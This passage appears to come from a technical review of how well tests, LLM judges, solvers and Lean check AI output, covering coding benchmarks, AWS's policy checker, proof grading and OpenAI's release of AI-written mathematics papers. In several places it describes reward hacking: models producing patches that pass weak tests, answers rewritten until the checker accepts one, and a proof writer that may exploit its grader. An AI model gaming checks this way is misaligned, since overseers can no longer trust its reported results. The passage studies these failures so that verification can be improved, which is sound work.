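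The 31 patches that failed the tests provide a small check on how often tests reject correct patches. They covered 27 issues, and the maintainers accepted a failing patch for only one. This result can be consistent with OpenAI's finding that at least 16% of the problems have flawed tests, because a patch for a problem with an unfair test may also be wrong, in which case the test is right to reject it. The maintainers also judged more than correctness, so a patch that worked but was badly written would not have counted as a wrongful rejection. The sample of 27 issues from three projects is too small to rule out a substantial false negative rate.

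### Tests written by language models

A model can write more tests when the existing ones are too weak, but the new tests can reject correct patches. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write tests that would reject particular wrong patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. 61.9% of the resulting tests also failed on the reference patch, so adding them unchecked would have made the benchmark reject the developers' own fix. Gupta and Joshi write in their survey that such tests trade false positives for false negatives.

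Most of these bad tests are easy to catch by running the new tests on the reference patch and discarding any that the patch fails. But a test that accepts the reference patch may still reject other correct patches, as the tests for 53 problems did in Yu and colleagues' study.

Wu and colleagues describe a stricter experiment called SWEPatchTest, with 619 tasks and more than 82,000 patches. The best model configuration wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed on the reference patch for 59% of tasks. For only 9% of tasks, the tests also accepted every sampled patch labelled correct and rejected every one labelled incorrect. The 9% figure is not the share of useful tests, because one misjudged patch is enough to fail a task and the labels come from the benchmarks' own imperfect tests. Still, a test that works on the reference patch often misjudges other patches.

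A developer with a new issue has no reference patch to check against. In another experiment in Wu and colleagues' review, researchers used model-written tests to choose among candidate patches. Of the patches these tests accepted, 47.8% passed the benchmark's tests, but the model-written tests also rejected 80% of the patches that would have passed the benchmark's tests. When the same model writes both the patch and the test, it may misread the issue the same way in both. In one study, 50 of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed model-written tests failed the hidden tests (22%). After the model revised its patches using the test results, more of them passed the model-written tests, but the share of those that failed the hidden tests rose to 25%.

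### LLM judges of patches

Rajan also had an LLM judge read each new test and decide whether it would reject the wrong patch and accept the reference patch, then ran the tests to check. Of the judge's 61 yes answers that could be checked by running the tests, 30 were wrong. When he first discarded the tests that failed on the reference patch, 16 of 42 were wrong. The judge reported that seven problems with weak tests had been repaired, but only one had. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites an earlier and much better result from the same project, nine repaired problems out of 11.

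The judge was unnecessary in this case, because running a test takes little effort and gives an exact answer. Judges are more useful for questions that running the code can't settle. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and gone into the training data for an open coding model. When run, 169 of them behaved differently from the reference patch in a situation the issue described. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged which of these differences were real errors and counted 60 wrong patches, or 6.9% of the 873. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same evidence, counted 88. No human checked either count.

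Judges can do much worse when they have no evidence from running the code. Rajan cites a study in which an LLM judge detected deliberately harmful patches for SWE-bench Verified problems with 55.4% accuracy.

Choosing the better of two solutions is easier, since the judge doesn't have to decide whether either is right. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent does by typing commands. An ordinary judge that scored each solution in whole numbers gave both the same score in 27% of comparisons. The researchers used finer scores, repeated the judgement, and had the judge assess several criteria separately. With these changes, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the better solution 78.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

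When the judge chose among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 at each task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 86.4%. This removed about a quarter of the failures, even though the judge was much weaker than Opus. Kwok and colleagues also report leading results on SWE-bench Verified. But in both benchmarks, success means passing the tests, so a judge that picks a wrong patch because it would pass scores as well as one that picks a correct patch. The judge also has to choose an attempt even if all five are wrong.

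### Benchmarks in use by late 2026

No single benchmark has replaced SWE-bench. Rajan's November survey covers three main successors: a repaired SWE-bench Pro, called V2; DeepSWE, another set of coding tasks; and newer versions of Terminal-Bench. All three still use tests to decide whether a solution is correct, but the tests themselves are checked more. For SWE-bench Pro V2, engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI had called about half that many tasks broken, although some of the repairs may have been minor.

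The repairs did not remove every weak test. Rajan had a model try to write patches that passed without matching the reference patch's behaviour, and it succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2 and 9 of 112 in DeepSWE. Incorrect passes are less common among ordinary submissions. Of the 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches that he checked, a model judged 12 to be wrong. On Terminal-Bench 2, 4 of 142 passing submissions were judged wrong. Version 2.1 repaired faults found in about 30% of the tasks, but it did not fix any of the tests that those four had passed.

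## Company rules turned into logic: a language model translates and a solver decides

Tests can check a software patch by running it, but a chatbot's answer that an employee can take parental leave has to be checked against a handbook written in ordinary English. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a checker for such answers called Automated Reasoning checks. Language models translate the handbook and the answer into logic. This translation is the only input to a *solver*, a formal checker that works out whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. The solver then decides whether the answer follows from the rules.

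### From the handbook to the verdict

In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues first turn the document into rules. A language model goes through it piece by piece, declaring variables, such as the number of months an employee has worked, and writing rules that connect them. The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and combines the rules into one set. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

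A person who knows the policy can then review the rules, although this step is optional. The reviewer reads each rule in logical notation or as an English sentence built from a fixed template, so no language model can distort the wording. The software warns about contradictory rules. The solver also generates test situations in which the rules give a definite result, and if the reviewer disagrees with that result, a rule is wrong.

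The second stage runs every time the chatbot answers a question. By default, three translations made by language models have to agree on the premises (the facts of the case) and the claim (what the chatbot concluded). If they don't, the checker reports an ambiguous translation. If they do, the solver looks for a situation in which all the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. There are three main verdicts:

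- **Valid**: no such situation exists, so the claim follows from the rules.
- **Invalid**: the claim is false in every situation that fits the rules and premises.
- **Satisfiable**: the claim is true in some situations and false in others, so the rules leave it undecided. The solver gives an example of each.

The solver first checks whether the premises contradict the rules, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. In a test on an airline's refund policy, one rule denied refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and another granted refunds to passengers denied boarding. A passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated falls under both. Without the check, the checker would have marked both "yes" and "no" as Valid. Instead it returned a fourth verdict, Impossible, and listed the two rules, which showed that the first rule lacked an exception.

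According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service only returns findings and doesn't block answers. The customer's own software then sends the answer, rewrites it or asks the user for more information.

### One answer accepted rightly and one wrongly

Suppose a handbook grants parental leave to full-time employees with more than 12 months of continuous service. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* writes a rule of this kind as

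```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

The arrow at the start means "if the first part is true, so is the second". An employee writes that she works full-time and has been with the company for 18 months, and the chatbot answers that she is eligible. The translation sets `isFullTime` to true and `tenureMonths` to 18. With these values, the rule implies that she is eligible, so the verdict is Valid, and the chatbot's answer is right.

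A colleague, who also works full-time, writes that he has 18 months of service in all, in two nine-month spells a year apart. The chatbot tells him that he is eligible too, which is wrong because his continuous service is only nine months. The translating models rely on a short description of each variable. If `tenureMonths` is described only as "How long the employee has worked", all three translations may well set it to 18, and the verdict is again Valid. The solver's inference is correct, but the premise it was given is false. AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy, and its improved description of `tenureMonths` specifies continuous employment.

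Even with the correct value of 9, the solver would return Satisfiable, not Invalid. The rule makes full-time employees with more than 12 months of service eligible but doesn't exclude anyone else, so the solver can find a situation in which the colleague is eligible. To contradict the chatbot's answer, the policy would also need the reverse rule, that everyone who is eligible meets both conditions. A reviewer has to notice that the "only" is missing, just as someone had to notice the missing conditions in the Lean benchmarks.

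A translation can also leave something out. AWS gives the example of a student who claims that a fake doctor's note allows them to hand in homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the verdict may be Valid. The software will probably list the fake note as untranslated text, but this won't help if the application checks only the verdict.

When the translation is right, the solver can catch errors that a language model misses. In An and colleagues' main example, a visitor over 65 asks whether $35.40 is enough to enter a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. With the usual senior discount she would pay $35.75. But the park also sells credits worth a dollar for 60 cents each. Using them reduces her discount but lowers the total to $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, acting as judges, both accepted the chatbot's answer and said the credits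 wouldn't help. The solver found the cheaper combination and returned Satisfiable.

### What the 99% measures

When AWS made the service generally available in August 2025, it used the figure in the title of its announcement, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). It repeated the claim of "up to 99% accuracy" in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The closest figure in An and colleagues' paper is 99.4%, but it measures what they call soundness:

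$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers checked}}.$$

The denominator includes right answers, which can't be false positives, and answers that the checker did not accept, so a checker that never accepted anything would have a soundness of 100%.

An and colleagues started from ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. They made wrong answers by removing conditions, reversing conclusions or merging contradictory answers. The result was 377 right answers and 186 that a checker should not accept. They checked each answer three times, which gave 1,689 verdicts, and nobody had reviewed the rules beforehand. Converted to the rates used here, the results for Amazon's checker and for language model judges were:

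| Checker | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations must agree | 1.8% | 85% | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 4.8% | 72% | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| LLM judge, three verdicts must agree | 5.4% | 68% | 92.4% | 98.2% |
| One Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge with extended thinking | 8.8% | 45% | 92.7% | 97.1% |

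With three translations, Amazon's checker accepted 169 right answers and 10 wrong ones. It rejected or failed to decide the other 89% of cases, and the paper's main table does not separate the two. If every verdict other than Valid counts as a rejection, the checker was right 42.4% of the time, so its accuracy in the ordinary sense was far below 99%.

A soundness above 99% is also easier to reach than it sounds. If a checker had accepted 179 of these answers at random, about 59 would have been wrong, but its soundness would still have been 96.5%. An and colleagues defend the measure by saying that their customers want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. They also say that it rewards abstention and should be reported alongside recall. These are fair reasons to use the measure, but they don't justify calling the result accuracy.

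Soundness also doesn't reflect how harder questions change the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If only 30% of a chatbot's answers were right and the checker's error rates stayed the same, the checker's soundness would still be 98.7%, but 22% of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

Amazon's checker accepted 10 wrong answers and the LLM judge accepted 30, but the judge also accepted more than twice as many answers overall. Among accepted answers, 5.6% of the checker's and 7.6% of the judge's were wrong, and the sample is too small to tell these rates apart. The test therefore shows that the checker is more cautious, but not that its acceptances are more reliable.

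Using a solver doesn't guarantee that a system will reject wrong answers either. An and colleagues also tested Proof of Thought and LINC, two other systems that combine a language model with a formal reasoner. Proof of Thought accepted 34% of the wrong answers. LINC accepted one wrong answer in 558 attempts, but it accepted fewer than 7% of the right ones and produced no verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases.

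All these figures come from the vendor, AWS, which employs almost all of the researchers. The modified data set is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly. An independent evaluation would need its own policies and questions, preferably with mistakes that real chatbots have made. An and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial errors may not be typical of real ones.

### Why agreement lowers both kinds of acceptance

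Requiring three translations to agree cut the number of wrong answers accepted from 27 to 10, but it also cut the number of right answers accepted from 317 to 169. A wrong answer is accepted only if all three translations contain the same error or an equivalent one. Right answers also need three matching translations, so if one model misreads a pronoun, the answer is not accepted. If each translation were correct 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be correct only 51% of the time.

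AWS lets customers set how many translations must agree. When at least two of three translations had to agree, the false positive rate in the test was 2.5% and the false negative rate was 83%.

If the errors had been independent, requiring three translations to agree should have let through less than one wrong answer in this test. Ten remained, probably for two reasons. Models tend to misread the same passages, as with the employee who had worked in two spells. The solver also uses the same policy rules for all three translations, so agreement between them can't reveal a wrong rule.

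Human review addresses the second problem. An and colleagues tested this on Ryanair's refund policy with 62 question-answer pairs. Before the review, the checker accepted 2 of 18 wrong answers and 11 of 44 right ones. Afterwards, it accepted none of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones. The review took several hours, partly because the policy was unclear. For example, it says a passenger "may" be entitled to a refund after a five-hour delay, but doesn't specify whether this applies if the passenger took the flight.

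Better rules reduced both kinds of error, whereas a stricter agreement threshold reduces one but increases the other. However, the evidence is thin because only about a third of the questions were held back from the review, and with 18 wrong answers, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 15%. More than half of the right answers still failed to get a Valid verdict.

Another way to test a translation is to reverse it. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again. A formal tool then checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent, and a mismatch indicates which step went wrong. They tried this on two Texas legal codes. Equivalence is evidence that the translation is faithful, but not proof, because both versions can contain the same misreading.

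### Rewriting answers until one passes

When the solver doesn't accept a chatbot's answer, the chatbot can use the solver's explanation to rewrite it, for instance by adding the condition that separates the true case from the false one. An and colleagues tried this with policies from six businesses, after people had reviewed the rules. Three rounds of rewriting raised the share of Valid answers from 9% to 46%. In another breakdown, rewriting fixed 69% of Satisfiable answers within five rounds, but only 25% of answers with ambiguous translations and none of the Impossible ones. For ambiguous translations, it usually works better to improve the policy's variables.

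These percentages count Valid verdicts, and the checker that issued the verdicts also guided the rewriting. Repeated attempts give a wrong answer more chances to pass. If each attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of wrongly passing, the chance of at least one wrongly passing would be 7% over four attempts and 18% over eleven. The actual risk could be higher or lower because the rewrites depend on each other and on the feedback.

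Fourteen questions could not be answered from the source documents, so the correct response was to abstain. After up to ten rewrites, Amazon's checker had accepted an answer to one of them. Three LLM judges that had to agree accepted answers to nine, and three other methods based on language models accepted answers to all 14. The large difference is somewhat reassuring, but 14 questions is a small sample.

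### Access policies, which are formal from the start

Amazon also uses solvers to analyze access policies, which determine who may read, change or delete what in its cloud. These policies need no translation because administrators write them in a fixed format of "allow" and "deny" statements, and the cloud enforces exactly that text. Backes and colleagues described a solver-based analysis of these policies in 2018, in a paper cited by *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025).

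Suppose an administrator wants to know whether anyone outside the company can read a folder of salary records. A solver can search all possible requests for an outside request that the policy would allow. If it finds one, that request is a loophole. If none exists, and the solver's model of the policy language is correct, nobody outside the company can read the folder under that policy. No language model has to interpret a word such as "continuous", so the check doesn't require several translations to agree.

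The policy may still not be what the administrator intended, but at least the solver checks the same text that the cloud enforces. With a handbook, the English text binds the company, and the logical rules are one interpretation of it.

Translation errors can also occur when administrators describe access rules in ordinary language and a model writes the formal policy. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), which presents such a system, reports that earlier studies found language models can invent users, resources or attributes. A solver could still determine what such a policy permits, but not whether that is what the administrator asked for.

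### Mathematical answers translated into Lean

Researchers also combine translation with formal checking in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into Lean and then tries to prove them, with a precision of 84.5%. The figure comes from *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which used the system to train models on 7,500 mathematics problems without giving them the correct answers.

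For each problem, the model being trained produced eight solutions, and the most common final answer became the candidate answer. Other software translated the problem and the candidate answer into a Lean statement, checked whether the translation was consistent with the original, and searched for a proof. If Lean accepted a proof, the solutions that gave that answer earned a reward.

| Checker | Precision | False negative rate |
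|---|---|---|
| Translation and proof in Lean | 84.5% | 12.0% |
| LLM judge | 75.9% | 3.9% |

If both checkers graded the same answers, then for every 100 right answers, the Lean system accepted 88 right answers and about 16 wrong ones, while the judge accepted 96 right answers and about 31 wrong ones. The Lean system therefore accepted about half as many wrong answers, but also slightly fewer right ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the steps before the proof, such as translation. A wrong answer can pass if the system proves the wrong statement, as the audit of Lean benchmarks showed.

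The Lean system rejected far fewer right answers than Amazon's checker did, probably because its task is easier to formalize. A mathematics problem is usually short and self-contained, and Mathlib already defines most of its terms. To formalize a company handbook, a language model has to invent the variables and find exceptions that may be many pages apart. The two precision figures can't be compared directly, because the share of right answers may differ between the two tests.

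Chen and colleagues also tested how to treat answers for which Lean finds no proof. A missing proof can mean that the answer is wrong, or that the translation or the proof search failed. When they rewarded the most common answer anyway, which treats an undecided answer as accepted, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.2% on nine benchmarks and solved no problems on two sets from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. When they gave unproved answers no reward, it averaged 43.2%.

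The paper's method slightly penalized the unproved majority answer and rewarded the more common of the remaining answers. Training with it reached 43.9%, the same as training with the correct answers. On a second model, rewarding unproved answers also clearly did harm, but on a third it made almost no difference compared with giving no reward.

### Where such systems are in use

Amazon's checker is a commercial product. AWS offered it as a preview in December 2024, when customers had to request access (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)*, 2024). It has been generally available since August 2025. An and colleagues report that organisations have adopted it in education, finance and logistics, but they give no error rates from those uses.

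AWS News Feed's *How automated reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* (2026), which summarizes an Amazon post, names three users. Amazon's own logistics business reportedly cut an engineering review from eight hours to minutes, and the carmaker Lucid Motors reportedly cut financial forecasting from weeks to less than a minute. A customer listed as FETG reportedly reduced the effort of setting up rules by 80% and its compliance overhead by half. These are marketing claims about saved time and effort, not errors. A checker doesn't produce forecasts, so much of Lucid's saving presumably came from other parts of its system. The summary also lists healthcare, energy, insurance and pharmaceuticals as areas of use, which is weaker evidence than a named user.

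The tests on policies from Ryanair and the six businesses were experiments and don't show that those companies use the checker. Other researchers have built related systems that divide the work differently. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a language model answers narrow questions about a document and cites the relevant text, and formal rules then determine whether the document complies with company policy. *VERAFI* (2025) describes a financial assistant whose instructions include rules generated by Amazon's method. The rules guide the assistant's reasoning, but no solver checks its answer against them, so a language model still decides whether the rules have been followed.

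## Grading mathematical proofs written in ordinary language

Chen and colleagues' system translated only a problem and its final answer into Lean. Someone grading a whole written proof has to check the argument as well, because a wrong argument can lead to a true conclusion. Here is a short proof that *n*² − 1 is a multiple of 8 for every odd number *n*:

1. Write *n* = 2*k* + 1. Then *n*² − 1 = 4*k*(*k* + 1).
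2. Since *k* is even, *k*(*k* + 1) is even.
3. So 4*k*(*k* + 1) is a multiple of 8.

The statement is true, but step 2 is wrong because *k* can be odd. For *n* = 3, *k* is 1. The correct reason is that one of two consecutive numbers is always even.

### How a judge awards points

In the simplest set-up, an LLM judge receives only the problem and the proof. Under one set of instructions, printed in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), the judge must look for logical errors and unclear reasoning, list each specific issue, and award a whole number of points from 0 to 7, the same scale the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) uses.

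Many researchers also give the judge a reference solution and a marking scheme, which divides the points among the parts of the argument. A scheme for this problem might give three points for reaching 4*k*(*k* + 1) and four for showing that *k*(*k* + 1) is even, so the proof above would get three. Other studies ask the judge to name the first wrong step, which is a stricter test because a judge that missed the mistake in step 2 and marked step 3 wrong instead might still award the correct three points.

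### Judges compared with expert graders

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 AI-written proofs for 30 olympiad-level problems, graded by human experts. Language models sorted the proofs into four categories (correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect) without a reference solution or marking scheme. OpenAI's o3 did best, choosing the experts' category for 54.0% of the proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 44.3%. Guessing would give about 25%, since the categories are roughly equal in size.

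Checking final answers was far easier than grading proofs. In the same paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 800 short answers with reference answers. It accepted one of the 275 wrong answers and rejected eight of the 525 right ones.

Luong and colleagues also built a proof grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving it a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. They tested it on 840 proofs by 14 models. The average grades it gave each model had a correlation with the experts' averages of 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones. Averages can hide mistakes, however, because a grader that gives 7 points to a worthless proof and 0 to a perfect one leaves the model's average unchanged. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that the same grader recognised 92% of correct proofs but marked 98 almost correct ones as correct. The grader is good enough to rank models, but it is not enough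 on its own for deciding whether to rely on a particular proof. Luong and colleagues recommend using it alongside human graders.

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested newer judges on the same benchmark. He gave them the reference solution but not the marking scheme, and counted a grade of 6 or 7 as a pass. The human experts had passed 341 of the 1,000 proofs. Converted to the rates used here, his results were:

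| Judge | Proofs graded | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1,000 | 28% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,000 | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000 | 10% | 19% |
| At least two of these three pass the proof | 1,000 | 16% | 9% |
| All three pass the proof | 1,000 | 7% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 17% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 18% | 11% |

The three small models have published weights and are cheap to run. Grading a proof cost about a sixth of a cent with GPT-OSS-120B and about 16 cents with Claude Opus 4.7, but their overall agreement with the experts was similar. The rates for the two large models are less certain, because only 57 of their 200 proofs deserved a pass.

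When all three small models had to agree, they still passed 45 proofs that the experts had failed. Most of these were borderline, with 32 receiving 4 or 5 points from the experts. The judges could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a proof worth 5 had to either fail with 1 or pass with 6. This restriction explains the other 13 less well. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 25 of the 45 without seeing any earlier grades, and it agreed with the experts on 15.

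The rates changed on a second benchmark, ProofBench, which has 435 proofs. The rule that all three judges must agree had a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 41%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the three judges on the first benchmark, was the worst on ProofBench, while Gemma-4-31B went from worst to best.

### What happens without a reference solution

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested the same judges with and without help. They inserted errors into reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade the resulting 48 proofs. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a six-point disagreement counts 36 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

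With a reference solution and a marking scheme, no judge's agreement with the two experts reached 0.70, which is sometimes used as a minimum for automated scoring in education. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. Without the extra material, the best judge reached only 0.53. The average drop was much smaller, about 0.06, partly because many judges agreed poorly with the experts either way. Some small models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without the reference, which they often failed to follow.

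Several judges also graded too generously. Even with all the help, Gemini 3 Pro's grades were on average 1.4 points too high and Kimi K2.5's were more than two points too high. Ospanov and colleagues raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 by having a model argue for each of the eight possible grades and then assess how fair each argument was, but the method needs a reference solution. These figures are rough because the test used only 48 proofs and artificial errors.

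A reference seems to help weaker judges most. Grayzel cites a study by Naik and colleagues in which cheap judges without a reference were about 10% less accurate than leading models. In his own test, where every judge had a reference, the gap disappeared.

Newer models have replaced all the judges in these studies and may well make fewer errors. Disagreement among human graders limits how precisely anyone can measure any improvement. The two experts in Ospanov and colleagues' study gave the same grade to 58% of the proofs and were within one point on 85%. On research-level problems, *IMProofBench* (2025) found that pairs of human graders gave the same grade 56% of the time, even though the scale ran only from 0 to 3.

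### Proofs of false statements

LLM judges can also accept a proof of something false. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes an algebra problem that asked for a proof of a false statement. Some models' proofs claimed that *K*[*x*, *y*], the ring of polynomials in two variables, is a principal ideal domain, meaning that every ideal in it consists of the multiples of a single polynomial. The ideal of polynomials with no constant term is a counterexample. It contains both *x* and *y*, but the only polynomials that divide both are constants, and every polynomial is a multiple of a nonzero constant. Human graders gave these proofs 0, but nearly every leading LLM judge gave them 0.9 or 1.0 out of 1.

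The opposite error occurred on a problem about minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network with the lowest total weight. Half of the statement was false, and a judge marked down a solution for refuting that half when the problem had asked for a proof. Barring a bug or a faulty translation into Lean, Lean would not have accepted a proof of this statement or the previous one.

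Such blind spots matter more when a model keeps revising a proof until a judge accepts it. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a proof-writing system and compares an automated grader's scores with those of human experts. The experts graded one full run of the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with Gemini 3 Pro, and their scores were close to the automated grader's. The paper suggests treating a large gap as a possible sign that a model has learned to exploit the grader. The comparison has to be repeated whenever the model or the grader changes.

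### FaithSieve: checking one step at a time

A Lean proof can't be compared directly with a written one. If a prover translated the claim about odd numbers into Lean and proved it, the Lean proof would be valid, but step 2 of the written proof would still be wrong. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses Lean to check individual steps and a language model to select what to check and interpret the results.

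The language model first breaks the proof into small steps. For each step, it records the assumptions and the goal before and after, much as Lean does while someone writes a proof. It then rates how suspicious each step looks. Because formal checks are slow, the system starts by checking the earliest suspicious step and a few before it.

Next, the model writes out the exact claims that must be true for each of these moves to be valid. For step 2, one such claim is "if *n* = 2*k* + 1, then *k* is even". The model translates the claim into Lean and repairs the translation until it compiles. A prover then tries to prove the claim or, if it looks wrong, to refute it. Here *k* = 1 is a counterexample. Simple numerical calculations go to a computer algebra program instead.

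Before the prover starts, a language model compares the translation with the original claim. Without this test, a translator might add "*k* is even" as an assumption. Lean would then easily prove that *k*(*k* + 1) is even, and the error would disappear. The faithfulness score is

$$S = \sqrt{P \times C} \times H,$$

where *P* measures how well the translation preserves the premises, *C* does the same for the conclusion, and *H* is an overall rating that covers problems such as a reversed implication. Each is between 0 and 1. A translation that keeps the conclusion but loses half the premises scores at most 0.71, and one that loses the conclusion entirely scores 0. If the score is too low, the system revises the translation, and if that fails it records the result as inconclusive.

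Finally, the system collects the evidence for each original step and reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. A prover timeout does not count against a step. If no step has reliable evidence against it, the language model makes the final decision using all the evidence collected.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 350 olympiad-style proofs in algebra and number theory, which GPT-4o had written and experts had marked. A method was right if it named the first wrong step or correctly reported that there was none:

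| Method | With GPT-5.4 | With Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, reading the proof once | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Small moves reviewed without formal checks | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Full system | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| Full system with the faithfulness test relaxed | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Full system without splitting steps into small moves | 60.9% | 62.3% |

GPT-5.4 gained nine points, mostly from the formal checks. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, gained 20 points, 17 of them from reviewing small steps alone. With a looser faithfulness test, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than when it judged the proofs on its own, so unfaithful formal evidence can be worse than none.

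On the simpler question of whether a proof was correct, GPT-5.4 alone was wrong about 41 of the 350 proofs and the full system was wrong about 22, counting both false positives and false negatives. On 200 university-level proofs, the full system identified the wrong step, or correctly found no error, 84.5% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the judge alone. The full system did no better than the judge alone in convex optimization, one of the six subjects.

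Of the six models tested as judges, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 was the best at finding the first error. The proofs came from a much older model, though, and a current model's mistakes are probably harder to spot. A result from FaithSieve is less certain than a Lean proof because a language model splits the argument, translates the claims and scores the translations.

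### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Most of the results were supposed to be new, so nobody had reference solutions for the problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough.

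A day later the company withdrew three manuscripts. The Indian Express reports that a sign error in one had invalidated an argument, along with a construction that the other two used. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes that included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and an updated citation. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit had found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals.

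Of the 719 main results that remained, 300 (42%) had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. Infobae reports that Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann proof, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expected errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

The 17 corrected or withdrawn manuscripts are 2.4% of the original release, but this counts only problems found in the first days, when few people can have read much of the collection. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. The published counts do not separate manuscripts with Lean proofs from those without, so they give no error rate for either group.

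Even separate counts would be hard to compare, because nobody assigned manuscripts to the two groups at random. Mathlib covers some fields better than others, so the groups probably differ in subject and difficulty. Attempts to formalize a wrong proof also tend to fail, which leaves that proof in the group without Lean. Some of the difference in error rates would therefore reflect which proofs could be formalized. Mathematicians also choose which manuscripts to read, so if they mostly examined famous problems or manuscripts without Lean proofs, they would find more errors there.

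A Lean proof may also differ from the written argument published with it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* says the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it. According to The Indian Express, a later preprint argued that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the paper. If so, the theorem could be true and formally proved even if the paper's argument contained a mistake. FaithSieve was designed to avoid this problem by checking the written steps themselves.

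A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the collection, and its answer described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence of an error, because LLM judges without a reference do poorly even on olympiad problems. An expert would need to audit the manuscript to tell whether it or the judge was wrong.

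OpenAI could have avoided much of this uncertainty by releasing the results with Lean proofs first, as Alex Townsend of Cornell University suggested. It had been more careful with an earlier and much smaller set, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which every result had a Lean proof. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in that set used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, a problem proof assistants don't check for.

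Formalizing the remaining manuscripts is becoming realistic. According to The Indian Express, formalizing the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work, while Anthropic said in September that Claude had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### Proofs that convince without explaining

Some mathematicians object that even a correct Lean proof may be little use to them. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that a proof matters mainly for the intuition and techniques it offers others. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, made a related argument in a lecture three days after OpenAI's release, comparing open problems to lighthouses, which guide people but are not their destination. Failed attempts and partial results can teach more than the final solution, and a machine that goes straight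 to the solution may leave mathematicians less to learn from.

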